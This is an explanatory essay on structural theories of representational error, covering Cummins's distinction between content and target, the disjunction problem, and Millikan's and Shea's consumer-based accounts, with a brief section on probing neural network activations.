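# Content and target in structural theories of representational error

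## What representation, structure and error mean

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a physical thing that has a meaning. Sentences on paper and street maps are representations, and most cognitive scientists think that some patterns of brain activity are too. Structural theories hold that at least some representations represent things by sharing a pattern of relations with them, as the dots on a map are arranged like the towns in a region. The approach is popular, and Artiga (2026) lists about ten authors who have defended versions of it.

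A structural theory of representation must explain how a representation can be wrong. A brain state that does not match the scene in front of an animal might be a mistaken picture of that scene or an accurate picture of another one, and resemblance alone does not determine which. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) proposed distinguishing what a representation depicts from what a system is using it to depict on a given occasion, and treating error as a mismatch between the two.

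### An old metro map

A traveller has a ten-year-old metro map. It shows one line with four stations, in the order North Gate, Market, Museum, Harbour. The operator has since dug a new tunnel, and trains now reach Harbour before Museum. The traveller wants to go to Museum, so he boards at North Gate, counts two stops and gets out at Harbour.

The *vehicle* is the thing that does the representing, here the sheet of paper with its ink marks. In a brain or a computer, it would be some physical or computational state. The *content* is what the vehicle represents things as being. It can be thought of as a condition, which a metro meets if its stations come in the order the map shows. The old metro met this condition. The *target* is what a particular use of the vehicle is supposed to represent. The traveller is using the map for today's metro, which does not meet the condition, so this use of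 the map is in error.

Strictly, the *application* of a vehicle to a target is correct or in error, not the vehicle itself. A historian who uses the old map to learn how people reached the harbour ten years ago makes no mistake, though the vehicle and its content are the same. Error also comes in degrees, because a vehicle's content can fit its target more or less well, and this degree of fit is called *accuracy*. Someone bound for Market would have arrived without trouble, because the old map still fits that part of the line.

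The map in this example gets much of its meaning from people. A mapmaker chose the symbols, and the traveller could explain what the map was for. Nobody does this for states inside a head. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats, but that explaining the content of thoughts in the same way would start a regress. Some states must therefore have content that does not depend on an interpreter, and there is, in Shea's words, "no agreed answer" to the question of what gives them that content.

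### The horse and the cow

A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, and a state that could never be false would not be that belief. For this reason, many philosophers treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Some signs lack this capacity. If twelve rings in a stump indicate twelve years of growth, in the sense in which smoke indicates fire, then the tree did grow for twelve years.

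The simplest theory of content fails this requirement. It holds that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it, so a symbol means horse because horses cause it. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, shows the problem with a symbol S that is supposed to mean horse but is one day caused by a horsey-looking cow. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if S means whatever causes it, and cows of this sort in these conditions also cause it, then S means *horse or cow*. The animal is a horse or a cow, so the person was right. The same reasoning applies to anything else that ever causes the symbol, so each apparent mistake becomes a correct use of a symbol with a wider meaning.

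Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". Its usual name goes back to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Counting only reliable causes does not solve the problem. Cummins argued in an earlier chapter on Fodor, *Covariance II*, that even a cow causes the symbol reliably if the circumstances are described in enough detail (this light, this distance, this cow). Some mistakes are also regular. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a symbol that shrews reliably trigger, and is still wrong about shrews.

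Most repairs try to single out the causes that determine a symbol's content. One repair includes only what would trigger the symbol in ideal conditions, with good light and a working visual system. Boghossian, following Fodor, objects that thoughts also cause one another. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows. Something other than a cow has then caused the cow symbol without any malfunction, so requiring ideal conditions does not exclude such causes.

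Fodor's own repair was subtler. Shrews trigger the mouse symbol only because mice do, but mice would still trigger it if people learned to spot shrews. The shrew link depends on the mouse link and not the other way round, so the symbol means mouse. In *Covariance II*, Cummins asks what it would take to break each link. We can break the shrew link alone by supposing that shrews stop looking like mice. But if we break the mouse link the same way, by supposing that mice stop looking like mice, shrews still trigger the symbol. The dependence is asymmetric only if the two cases follow different rules. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument, and the objection arguably makes Fodor's proposal look contrived without refuting it. No repair has won general agreement.

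The difficulty arises because the crude causal theory uses one relation to fix both what the symbol means and what the person is applying it to. This is like saying that an old metro map depicts whichever metro its owner is riding. A theory could avoid the difficulty by letting something other than the present cause fix the content, and shared structure is one candidate.

### Structural correspondence

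A structure, in the mathematical sense, is a set of elements together with some relations among them. Take one structure with elements *U* and a relation *R*, and another with elements *U\** and a relation *R\**. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping *f*, which assigns to each element of *U* an element of *U\**, such that for all *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ in *U*:

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) holds if and only if *R\**(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)) holds.

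If there are several relations, each needs a partner, and the condition must hold for every pair. Votsis states the condition in essentially this form in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*.

On the metro map, *U* is the set of four dots and *R* is the relation of being neighbours on the printed line. *U\** is the set of four stations, and *R\** holds between two stations when trains run between them without stopping. The mapping *f* sends each dot to the station whose name is beside it. The four dots make six pairs, all of which pass the test for the metro of ten years ago. For today's metro, four pass and two fail. Trains no longer run nonstop between Market and Museum, which are neighbours on the map, and they now run nonstop between Market and Harbour, which are not. The share of pairs that pass is a crude measure of accuracy, and a traveller who cares about one station in particular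 would want to weight the pairs differently.

The two relations need not be of the same kind; ink lines can represent train services, for example. Place cells are a well-known biological example. These are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connection strengths mirrors the pattern of distances.

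The strictest kind of correspondence is an *isomorphism*, in which *f* pairs each element of *U* with a different element of *U\** and leaves no element of *U\** out. A *homomorphism* is looser. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, describes it as a mapping that may send several elements to one and may leave out some elements of the second structure. For example, a mapping from a city's metro platforms to the dots on its metro map sends all four platforms at a big interchange to one dot. Many textbook definitions also drop half of the "if and only if" and require only that relations in the first structure carry over to the second. A *partial* mapping is looser still, since it covers only some of the elements or preserves only some of the relations. Most real maps need this looseness because the thickness of the ink and the curve of the line usually correspond to nothing.

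Isaac also warns that a claim of isomorphism, such as "the brain state is isomorphic to the scene", has no definite meaning until someone says which relations the mapping must preserve. For example, the natural numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, so they match as bare collections. But no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no natural number between 2 and 3.

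The mapping must be specified too. Today's metro is still a line of four stations. If the dot marked Museum is mapped to Harbour station and the dot marked Harbour to Museum station, all six pairs pass. A *mapping rule* specifies which parts and relations of the vehicle stand for which parts and relations of the domain, and the map is wrong only under the rule that its printed names establish. Brain states have no printed names to establish such a rule. Because some correspondence is very easy to find, structural theorists rarely treat one as enough to make something a representation. Many also require that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that helps to explain why the system succeeds at some task. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, uses homomorphism to explain content and holds that separate causal or intentional mechanisms determine the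 target.

### What a trained network adds

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable *weights*, and passes on a number called its activation. If a layer has *n* units, its activations at a given moment form a list of *n* numbers, *h*, which we can treat as a point in an *n*-dimensional *activation space*. The distances and directions between points in this space are relations that a structural theory can use.

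Williams discusses an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained only on text. They treated the activation pattern for each word as a point and compared these points with a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce nearby points, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Under the definition above, the elements are activation patterns in one structure and colours in the other, and the relation is something like "closer to this one than to that one".

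Training, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them in a very large number of small steps to raise or lower a quantity called the *training objective*. Many language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Other models learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. The next-token objective scores only predictions about text, so any order the colour points have arose because it helped with those predictions or as a by-product.

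Researchers look for such order with a *probe*, a separate and usually very simple model that they train to read a property from the activations. A linear probe for dates computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where the list of numbers *w* gives a direction in activation space and *b* is a constant. In work that Williams also describes, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from language models. Activity along certain directions followed the order of the events in time.

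A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. Williams raises two further doubts about such correspondences. The match may be a coincidence, or it may hold only because the world's structure resembles some structure in the text, in which case the text explains the model's behaviour. Coincidence is also a practical worry. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models leave more room for spurious correlations. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models' activation spaces disappeared, though some local ones remained.

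An *intervention* tests more directly whether the model uses what the probe found. The experimenter changes the activations while the network is running, for instance by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction that seemed to carry dates and *α* sets the size of the change. If the model then gives a later date for the event and its other answers stay much the same, later layers probably depend on that direction. If nothing changes, the probe may have found order that does not affect the model's answers.

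Even a successful intervention on a network's internal state does not settle what that state represents. Suppose a network trained to label photographs enters the same internal state for horses and for one brown cow in poor light. An engineer counts the output "horse" as an error because the dataset labels the photograph "cow", but the internal state has no label to check it against. It could be a horse state misapplied to a cow, a horse-or-cow state applied correctly, or a state for large brown animals that is accurate about both. Landau and Keren argue that measures of correlation and structural similarity cannot decide between such options.

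On Cummins's proposal, the choice depends separately on both the state's content and its target, which is what the network was using the state to represent. In the metro case the two are easy to distinguish, since the printer fixed the content and the traveller fixed the target. In a network, a single course of training shapes both the states and everything that uses them, so it is an open question whether content and target can be distinguished at all. If they can, what fixes the target might be the training objective, the way later layers use the state, the purposes of the people who built the network, or the interests of whoever is trying to explain it.

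## The view that structure fixes content and function fixes the target

Theories of content usually begin with what a symbol means and then try to explain error. Cummins instead asked first what makes a representation an error, and used the answer to constrain theories of content. He admitted that this might be little more than "squeezing the balloon in a different place", but he was tired of the disjunction problem and thought a different problem would at least be welcome.

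Cummins (1992) had already distinguished content from target in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, while criticising conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning consists in the part it plays in inference. He found that theory inadequate for content but plausible for targets. In the 1996 book he develops both halves of the idea, arguing that structure fixes what a vehicle represents and that the functions of the mechanisms that produce it fix what it is supposed to represent.

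### The chess machine

Cummins's main example is a program playing a chess endgame. White has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone black king. The program represents a position with a matrix, POS(row, column), which has one entry per square. In the current position, P₁, POS(1,7) holds the black king, POS(2,6) the bishop, POS(3,5) the knight and POS(3,7) the white king. Every other entry is 0.

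A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD works out where a line of play would lead:

1. It anticipates that the black king will step into the corner at (1,8). White's pieces would then cover every square next to it, so a careless white move would leave black without a legal move, and the game would be a draw by stalemate.
2. To prevent this, it tries moving the white king back to (4,6), which frees the square (2,8).
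3. It anticipates that the black king will go there. Cummins calls this sequence of three moves M.
4. To judge M, it requires a matrix for the resulting position, P₂, with the kings on (2,8) and (4,6) and the other pieces where they were.
5. It builds a different matrix, R₃, which places the pieces as they stand in some other position, P₃.
6. P₃ is a stalemate, so LOOK-AHEAD treats M as leading to a draw and rejects the white king's move.

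The vehicle here is the matrix R₃. Its content is P₃, or more exactly the condition that a board meets when its pieces are arranged as in the matrix. The target is P₂, because the function of building a matrix at that point in the computation is to represent the position after M. The error is that P₂ does not meet the condition. R₃ itself is not defective, and it would be correct in a game that had reached P₃.

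Content and target also explain different things. The target explains why the program built a matrix at this moment, but not why it built R₃ in particular. To explain that, one would have to trace the computation and find the error. The content of R₃ helps explain what the program did next, which was to reject a good move because R₃ showed a stalemate.

### Intenders

The target in this example depends on the job of one part of the program. Cummins calls a mechanism with such a job an *intender*, though the word does not imply a conscious intention. A simple visual system might have the function of representing the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects. The target of whatever it produces is then the present layout of those objects, and smaller intenders inside it might have edges or corners as their targets. Cummins had called these mechanisms "boxes" in 1992, but readers confused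 them with the "belief box" and "desire box" of other philosophers, which mark what a system does with a representation rather than what the representation is for.

His clearest example is programming variables. A chess program might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. Other parts of the program read this variable whenever they need the current position, and they use whatever matrix is stored there. Storing a matrix in CURRENT_POSITION therefore aims the matrix at the current position. The part of the program that stores the matrix is an intender. It makes the current position the target, and the state of the game determines which position that is. If the matrix shows some other position, the program plays as though that position were the current one.

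Intenders can also be nested. For example, the variable POSITION_AFTER_M has no definite target until another variable, M, holds a sequence of moves. Since a program can put any sequence into M, a few fixed intenders can generate an unlimited number of targets during a game.

Targets therefore belong to tokens, not types. A *type* is a kind of vehicle, such as any matrix with the pieces in just these places, and a *token* is one instance of it. R₃ has the same content wherever it occurs, but its tokens in POSITION_AFTER_M and CURRENT_POSITION have different targets. For the same reason, a vehicle cannot set its own target by describing it. Someone who reads the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is my target" forms a representation whose target is the meaning of the sentence, not the tower.

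The same vehicle can thus be correct in one intender and an error in another. Cummins imagines a dog, Rover, who has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the bell causes him to produce a food representation. A causal theory might have to treat this as a mistake, since no food is present, or else conclude that the representation means *food or bell*. Cummins says that Rover has made no error, because the intender's function is to represent the expected stimulus. The same representation would be an error in an intender whose function is to represent the current sound.

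In this example, "the expected stimulus" is ambiguous. It could mean whatever Rover expects, in which case this intender could hardly go wrong. It could also mean the stimulus that is about to arrive, in which case Rover is in error whenever the bell rings and no food comes. Cummins does not choose between these readings, and Rover's behaviour on ordinary days fits both.

### The content of an application

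When an intender produces a vehicle, the result is an application, and applications have contents of their own. Cummins gives a formula:

application content = *f*(represented content, target)

For any vehicle *r* and target *t*, the function *f* gives the application of *r* to *t* the content that *t* is as *r* represents it. When R₃ goes into POSITION_AFTER_M, the application has the content *that the position after M is P₃*, and when R₃ goes into CURRENT_POSITION, it has the content *that the current position is P₃*. An application is correct if its content is true and an error if its content is false.

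R₃ itself has neither of these contents, because it represents an arrangement of pieces, which cannot be true or false. The program may have no data structure with the content *that the position after M is P₃*, but Cummins still counts this as something the program believes. He concludes that a belief is an application that the system uses in the way typical of beliefs, rather than a stored sentence with the same content as the belief. For instance, the system draws inferences from the application and drops it when contrary evidence turns up.

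Two beliefs with the same content can have different targets, so knowing what an animal believes is not enough to tell what its representations are for. Suppose an animal has an intender for the contents of a basket, and this intender produces a representation of a cat. The animal then believes that the cat is in the basket. If another intender, for the location of the cat, produces a representation of the basket, the animal again believes that the cat is in the basket. But a picture of a cat, however good, would be an error if the intender for the cat's location produced it.

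The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the word "target" from Cummins. In its example, someone misperceives a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the application, in Cummins's terms, has the false content that the thing in the street is a cat.

### True answers that are wrong

Cummins thinks that treating representational error as falsity confuses two questions, whether a vehicle fits anything in the world and whether it fits the thing it is supposed to represent.

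His example is a multiple-choice examination. People recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and they also recognise letters more easily in pronounceable non-words. Cummins uses "superwords" for words and pronounceable non-words together. Two statements are then true:

- People recognise letters more easily in words than alone.
- People recognise letters more easily in superwords than alone.

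A student learns both but stores only the statement about words. On the exam, he must choose the statement that best describes the "word-superiority effect", and the right answer is the one about superwords. He retrieves the statement about words, which is true but is the wrong answer because the target was a different truth, a particular one about letters.

A true representation can also be an error. In a proof by contradiction, one supposes something false in order to refute it. A mathematician who needs to represent the false supposition but represents some truth instead has made an error. Similarly, a goal usually describes a state of affairs that does not yet exist, so representing the way things already are would be an error. Cummins found that English has no word for the opposite of error in this sense, and settled on *correctness*.

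One could reply that the student does have a false belief, namely that the statement about words is the best answer. Cummins can agree, because that belief is the content of the application. The example shows only that the stored statement can be true when the application is false, but that is enough for his argument. The example is still awkward for him, because its vehicle is a sentence stored in the mind. According to Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, he denies that sentences in human languages represent in his sense at all, and holds that they convey messages by convention. The chess matrix is therefore a better illustration of his view.

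### Why content and target have to come apart

Cummins writes that "error lives in the gap between target and content", and he argues that this gap exists only if the two can vary independently. If a vehicle's content settled its target, R₃'s target would be P₃, because R₃ represents P₃, and the chess program would have represented its target perfectly. If the target settled the content, R₃ would represent P₂, because the program used R₃ for the position after M, and again there would be no mistake. A theory of mental content therefore has to contain three theories: one of what vehicles represent, one of what fixes their targets, and one of how the two combine in an application.

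The argument works well against the crude causal theory, which leaves no gap between content and target. It does not quite establish that the two are independent, because a mismatch requires only that they differ on some occasions. If a vehicle's past uses helped to fix its content and its present use fixed its target, the two could still differ.

Cummins has a further argument against theories of that kind. In *More about Error*, the third chapter of his book, and in the fourth, he groups causal theories, conceptual role semantics and theories based on natural selection as "use theories". He says they all identify a vehicle's content with its target on the occasions when the system uses the vehicle correctly. They must then specify those occasions without referring to content, which he thinks they cannot do.

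On a use theory, the content of R₃ in the chess program depends only on what the program does with it. We want to say that the program plays chess and has made a mistake, but someone else might say that it plays "schess", a game in which the same move is a winning one, and that it has represented the schess position correctly. Cummins argues that, on such a theory, any evidence of error is better evidence that we have misinterpreted the program. Appealing to ideal use does not help, because nobody can say which uses fall short of the ideal without first knowing whether the game is chess or schess.

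He considers the proposal that correct uses are the ones that helped a creature's ancestors survive, and replies that inaccurate representations sometimes aid survival. This reply is disputed, and Millikan, whose own theory relies on natural selection, thinks he has misdescribed her position. But the schess case still shows that a theory on which use fixes content has to pick out a privileged set of uses, and that the quality of its account of error depends on how well it picks them.

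### Structure as the source of content

A theory of content that does not appeal to use needs a feature of the vehicle that stays the same from one use to the next. Cummins proposes structure. *Structural Semantics* (Johnson 2002), a dissertation that defends a related theory, sets out Cummins's account in detail. On that account, one structure represents another if and only if the two are isomorphic. Single elements represent things only in a derived sense. An entry in the chess matrix can stand for a square because the matrix as a whole corresponds to the board.

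Cummins illustrates the idea with a toy car, the Autobot, that can drive through a maze. As the car rolls forward, cogs on the rear axle pull a card through it, and a pin that controls the steering runs along a jagged slit in the card. The car gets through the maze because the bends in the slit match the turns in the maze. Nobody has to interpret the card for this explanation to work, and the slit would have the same shape if the card had never gone into a car. The view is attractive because it lets a representation have its content before the system uses it, so the content can help explain how well the system does.

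One odd consequence of the account is that a vehicle represents many things at once, because many things share its structure. If someone inserts the card that steers the car upside down, left bends in the slit meet right turns in the maze, and the car fails. But the slit still corresponds to the maze, with left and right exchanged. Cummins accepts that such correspondences are never unique. He holds that this does no harm, because the match or mismatch between content and target explains the car's success or failure. Millikan objects that one cannot say whether they match without a mapping rule.

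We would ordinarily call a badly drawn map of Chicago an inaccurate representation of Chicago. The other consequence of Cummins's theory is that the map is a perfect representation of any city laid out as it shows, and an error only when someone uses it for Chicago. Johnson argues that Cummins has therefore explained how systems misapply accurate representations, which she calls "performance error", but not misrepresentation itself. The disagreement seems to be partly about words. Cummins would say that misrepresentation is misapplication, and someone who accepts his treatment of R₃ has already accepted this.

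### Forced and unforced errors

Once content does not depend on use, it becomes possible to ask whether a system could have avoided a given error. In *More about Error*, Cummins borrows a distinction from tennis. Call the whole set of vehicles available to a system its *scheme*. A system makes a *forced error* in using *r* to represent *t* when:

1. *R* is the system's scheme for representing some domain, and *t* belongs to that domain.
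2. The system applies *r*, which is an element of *R*, to *t*.
3. No element of *R* represents *t*.

An *unforced error* has the same first two conditions, but the third is that *R* does contain an element that represents *t*, and *r* is not such an element.

Some errors are forced by the limits of a representational scheme. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent ratios of temperature. Its zero is arbitrary, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40, and anyone who reads ratios off the scale will get them wrong. Similarly, a map printed in three colours cannot always give neighbouring countries different colours. Unforced errors are more familiar. A zoologist who knows what a vole is may still mistake one for a mouse, whereas someone who has never heard of voles may be unable to avoid that mistake.

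A system can also have an adequate scheme without being able to exploit it. Galileo let the area of a figure represent the distance that a moving body covers. If the body speeds up unevenly, one side of the figure is curved. The figure still represents the distance, but the geometry of the time could not compare its area with the areas of other figures. In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and several co-authors later used cases like this to object to rival theories.

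These distinctions matter for psychology because different errors need different remedies. Young children make systematic mistakes with arithmetic word problems. According to Cummins, followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget think that these errors are forced and that the child needs a richer scheme. Their opponents think that the child already has an adequate scheme but makes mistakes in processing. Cummins argues that use theorists cannot state this dispute, because a forced error requires vehicles that never apply correctly to the things the system uses them for, which leaves no correct uses to determine their content. His example is Kant's view that human vision constructs only Euclidean images. If physical space is not Euclidean, those images are always slightly wrong, but a use theorist would have to say that their content was non-Euclidean all along.

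This is some of Cummins's best evidence that psychologists need content to be independent of at least some uses. It is weaker evidence that content is independent of all uses, since a use theorist might derive the content of a complex vehicle from parts that have correct uses elsewhere.

### Accuracy and effectiveness

Cummins proposes replacing the all-or-nothing notion of correctness with accuracy. He distinguishes accuracy from truth because philosophers have found it very hard to make sense of one falsehood being "more true" than another, while everyone understands that one map can be more accurate than another.

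The harm an inaccuracy does depends on more than its size. Treating weight as if it were mass can produce large errors, but they are harmless if the aim is only to find out which of two nearby objects has the greater mass, whereas a small error about a mushroom can be fatal. Greater accuracy can also make a representation harder to use. A map that includes every feature of a region may be unreadable on a single atlas page, and a traveller would do better with one that leaves things out. Cummins calls a representation *effective* to the extent that using it serves the system well.

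Cummins's most careful example is a field mouse that has to tell hawks from crows, which are much more common. A quick recognition system that often takes crows for hawks, but never hawks for crows, is less accurate than a slower system with fewer false alarms. It is more effective, though, because the mouse has little time. He adds that this is a fact about the two recognition systems, not about the hawk representation. When the bird is a crow, a hawk representation does the mouse no good and wastes its time and energy.

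Accuracy can even be useless to an animal. Light bends as it enters water, so a fly above a pond is not where it appears to be from underwater. A trout whose jumping routine already corrects for this would gain nothing from a visual system that represented the fly's true position. If we defined accuracy as whatever serves the animal, we could not say that the trout does well with an inaccurate representation, or that the mouse's false alarms are inaccurate.

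Johnson doubts that the theory can allow degrees of accuracy. Isomorphism either holds or it does not, and a vehicle is isomorphic to its content by definition, so every vehicle seems to represent its content perfectly. But on Cummins's view, accuracy depends on the fit between content and target, and two structures can be more or less alike. The theory does need a measure of likeness. With the old metro map, how much each pair of stations should count depended on where the traveller was going. If this holds generally, then use affects how accurate a representation is, even if it doesn't affect what it represents.

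### How functions fix targets

Cummins considers two ways of spelling out the functions of intenders, which the theory has so far taken for granted. He prefers to say that a system's target is what the system "expects to find" when it reads the vehicle. This is another technical phrase. It means that the system's design assumes that whatever a certain intender produces will represent a certain thing, just as a program's design assumes something about what CURRENT_POSITION will hold. He rejects the alternative, that the target is whatever the system needs to represent in order to succeed, because success depends on many things besides one representation. There may be nothing the system could have represented that would have brought success, and a chess program may do well by luck after wrongly rejecting a move whose consequences it had misrepresented.

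Biological systems have no programmer to make such assumptions. Millikan reads Cummins as proposing to explain them through some naturalistic theory of function, such as her own, on which a mechanism's function is what natural selection preserved it for doing. According to Johnson, Cummins's chapter on function sets two requirements that existing theories fail to meet. First, one type of vehicle must be able to have different representational functions on different occasions, but existing theories assign functions to types of events. Cummins meets this requirement by giving the functions to intenders, which pass them on to the tokens they produce. Second, an intender must be able to have the function of representing something that neither it nor its ancestors ever represented accurately, but existing theories tend to assume that a mechanism has succeeded at its job in the past.

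Cummins proposes that a mechanism has the function of representing *t* if the degree of fit between *t* and the vehicles the mechanism produces explains what it contributes to the larger system. For example, the old metro map fits the metro of ten years ago perfectly, but to explain why a passenger who relies on it today reaches Market easily and misses Museum, we have to know how well it fits today's metro. Today's metro is therefore the target, though the map has never fitted it completely. This proposal, the most developed part of Cummins's answer, allows for error without a history of perfect success.

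This view leaves open where the functions come from. Johnson shows the difficulty with a program she wrote to average five grades. A mistake in the loop let its counter reach six, so the program divided the total, 379, by 6 and gave an average of 63.2 instead of 75.8. If "function" means the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the program's function was to divide by 6, so content and target agree and the error disappears. If "function" means purpose, the target was the average of the five grades and the program was in error, but the purpose was Johnson's. Cummins says that a system's "architecture or design" fixes its targets, but in this case the architecture and the design give different targets.

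Cummins comes close to conceding the point for simple machines. He describes a device that looks like a calculator and receives 19, 18 and 25. It writes a 2 in the last place, carries 1 where addition requires 2, and writes a 5. One could call it an adder that has misrepresented a carry, or a "shmadder" that has worked perfectly, and Cummins sees little reason to prefer either description. He thinks the choice matters in richer systems, where it lets us separate bad representation from bad reasoning. If someone gives Sherlock Holmes false information, he will accuse the wrong person although his reasoning is flawless. This is a good reason to want determinate targets, but it does not explain what makes them determinate.

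Natural selection might determine the functions of intenders in living things, but one of Cummins's own arguments raises a problem for this view. Following Fodor, he objects that selection-based theories of content cannot determine whether a state in a frog's visual system represents flies or small moving particles, if enough of the particles around the frog are flies. If the functions of the frog's intenders also come from selection, the same doubt arises about their targets. A fit between the frog's states and flies would explain how it gets fed, but so would a fit between those states and the particles.

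## The view that use helps to fix content

Cummins held that function fixes a representation's target, while structure fixes its content. Millikan had already given function a larger role in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. On her view, a structure has content only if some mechanism has evolved or learned to read structures of that kind, and the way the mechanism reads them helps to determine that content.

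### The bee dance

In Millikan's theory, two mechanisms work together. The *producer* makes a structure, and the *consumer* reacts to it in a way that serves some purpose, such as finding food. The structure's content is the condition that had to hold in the world for such reactions to serve their purpose in the past. Those past successes matter because they explain why the consumer works as it does.

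Her main example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle of the dance to the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the number of waggles varies with the distance to the nectar. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that watch it are the consumers. When they see a dance at 40 degrees to the vertical, they fly off at 40 degrees from the sun. In the past this got them food if there was nectar in that direction, so the dance means that there is nectar at 40 degrees from the sun.

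A mapping rule connects the dances with the places, and the consumer determines which rule counts. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, illustrates this with two invented rules:

| Waggles | Regular rule | Irregular rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under the regular rule, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The irregular rule has no pattern. But suppose the watchers had evolved to fly the distances in the last column, and the nectar had been there often enough to make the trips worthwhile. The irregular rule would then determine the dances' content, although the dances would look the same. On Cummins's theory, a difference in the watchers could not change what the dances represent.

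The regular rule does have the advantage of extending to new cases. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, such a dance would have a content, because the watchers' way of turning angles into directions covers it. An irregular list gives no content to a dance that is not on it.

This account allows for error. If a bee dances at 40 degrees and the nectar is at 70, the watchers fly to the wrong place and the dance is false. The cause of the mistaken dance does not become part of its meaning, so the account avoids the problem that the horse and the cow pose for the crude causal theory.

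Cummins, following Fodor, doubted that selection could determine whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small moving particles. In his 2018 book, Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. This seems right, but it does not distinguish "fly" from "flying food". Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, still counts this kind of indeterminacy as a problem for theories that rely on function.

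### Where Millikan and Cummins agree

In her review of Cummins's book, Millikan suggests reading "isomorph" wherever he writes "representation". Much of the disagreement then disappears. Both philosophers hold that an isomorph by itself is not about anything in particular and cannot be wrong, and that the mechanism producing it has the job, on each occasion, of producing an isomorph of some particular thing. Millikan uses the term *intentional icon* for what Cummins calls an application, and they mean much the same by its content.

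For Cummins, the chess matrix R₃ is one representation that can have different targets. Millikan sorts intentional icons by both shape and target, so she would count R₃ in CURRENT_POSITION and R₃ in POSITION_AFTER_M as different icons. She says that up to this point she and Cummins differ only in how they use the word "representation".

Cummins and Millikan disagree about the mapping rule. Cummins holds that the producer succeeds if what it makes is isomorphic to the target, while Millikan requires it to be isomorphic under the rule that the consumer follows. If someone inserts the toy car's steering card upside down, the card still corresponds to the maze, but the car crashes. Millikan objects that on Cummins's theory an application can be correct even though the system that tries to use it breaks down.

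Cummins and Millikan also disagree about beliefs and desires. Cummins thinks that an application first has a content and the system then uses it as a belief, a desire or something else. Millikan thinks that content depends on this role from the start. A bee dance describes where the nectar is and also directs the watching bees to go there. Its descriptive content is what must already be true for their response to succeed, and its directive content is what the response is supposed to bring about. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) treats bird songs and rabbit thumps the same way. She argues that purely descriptive representations came with more sophisticated minds, because they affect behaviour only when combined with directive ones.

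They also look for structure in different places. Cummins usually means the structure inside one representation, such as the arrangement of streets on a map. A single bee dance has little structure of this kind. Instead, the whole range of possible dances corresponds to the range of possible nectar locations, so that turning the dance by 20 degrees turns the corresponding location by 20 degrees.

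Every dance concerns the sun, the hive and the nectar, so no feature of the dance varies to stand for them. Millikan holds that the dance's unchanging features represent them. Cummins would probably assign the sun, the hive and the nectar to the target, as he does the fact that R₃ is for the position after M. This part of the dispute looks like a choice of vocabulary, but the case of the upside-down card is a disagreement about when a representation is correct.

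### Whether the correspondence does any work

Millikan has described isomorphism as the basic relation of representing, and has brought in function only to explain error. Shea argues that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Any theory that assigns one condition to each honeybee dance produces a mapping from dances to conditions. The mere existence of an isomorphism explains nothing, because there are always many others, and it is the evolved responses of the bees that watch the dance that select this one.

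The criticism does not change Millikan's verdicts about content, but it casts doubt on whether her theory is structural. The bees would do equally well with the irregular list if each dance indicated the nectar's location just as reliably. Their success therefore depends on the correlation between each dance and a place, not on the relations among the dances.

Still, some correspondences do seem to be an achievement. Shea compares the Survey of India, which mapped the country for its colonial rulers, with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under some mapping, the pebbles already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers. The surveyors' years of work produced a correspondence that people could use, because map readers could easily see distances on paper and cared about distances on the ground.

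Shea turns this into a definition. Let *V* be a relation among vehicles and *H* a relation among things in the world. A structural correspondence between them is *exploitable* by a system if:

1. Processing in the system responds systematically to *V*.
2. *H*, and the things it relates, matter to the system's tasks.

For Shea, a task is roughly an outcome that the system can reach in varied circumstances and that selection, learning, survival or design has favoured. An exploitable correspondence fixes content if it also directly helps to explain how the system performs its tasks. In that case, the relation *V* holding between two vehicles represents that the relation *H* holds between the things they stand for.

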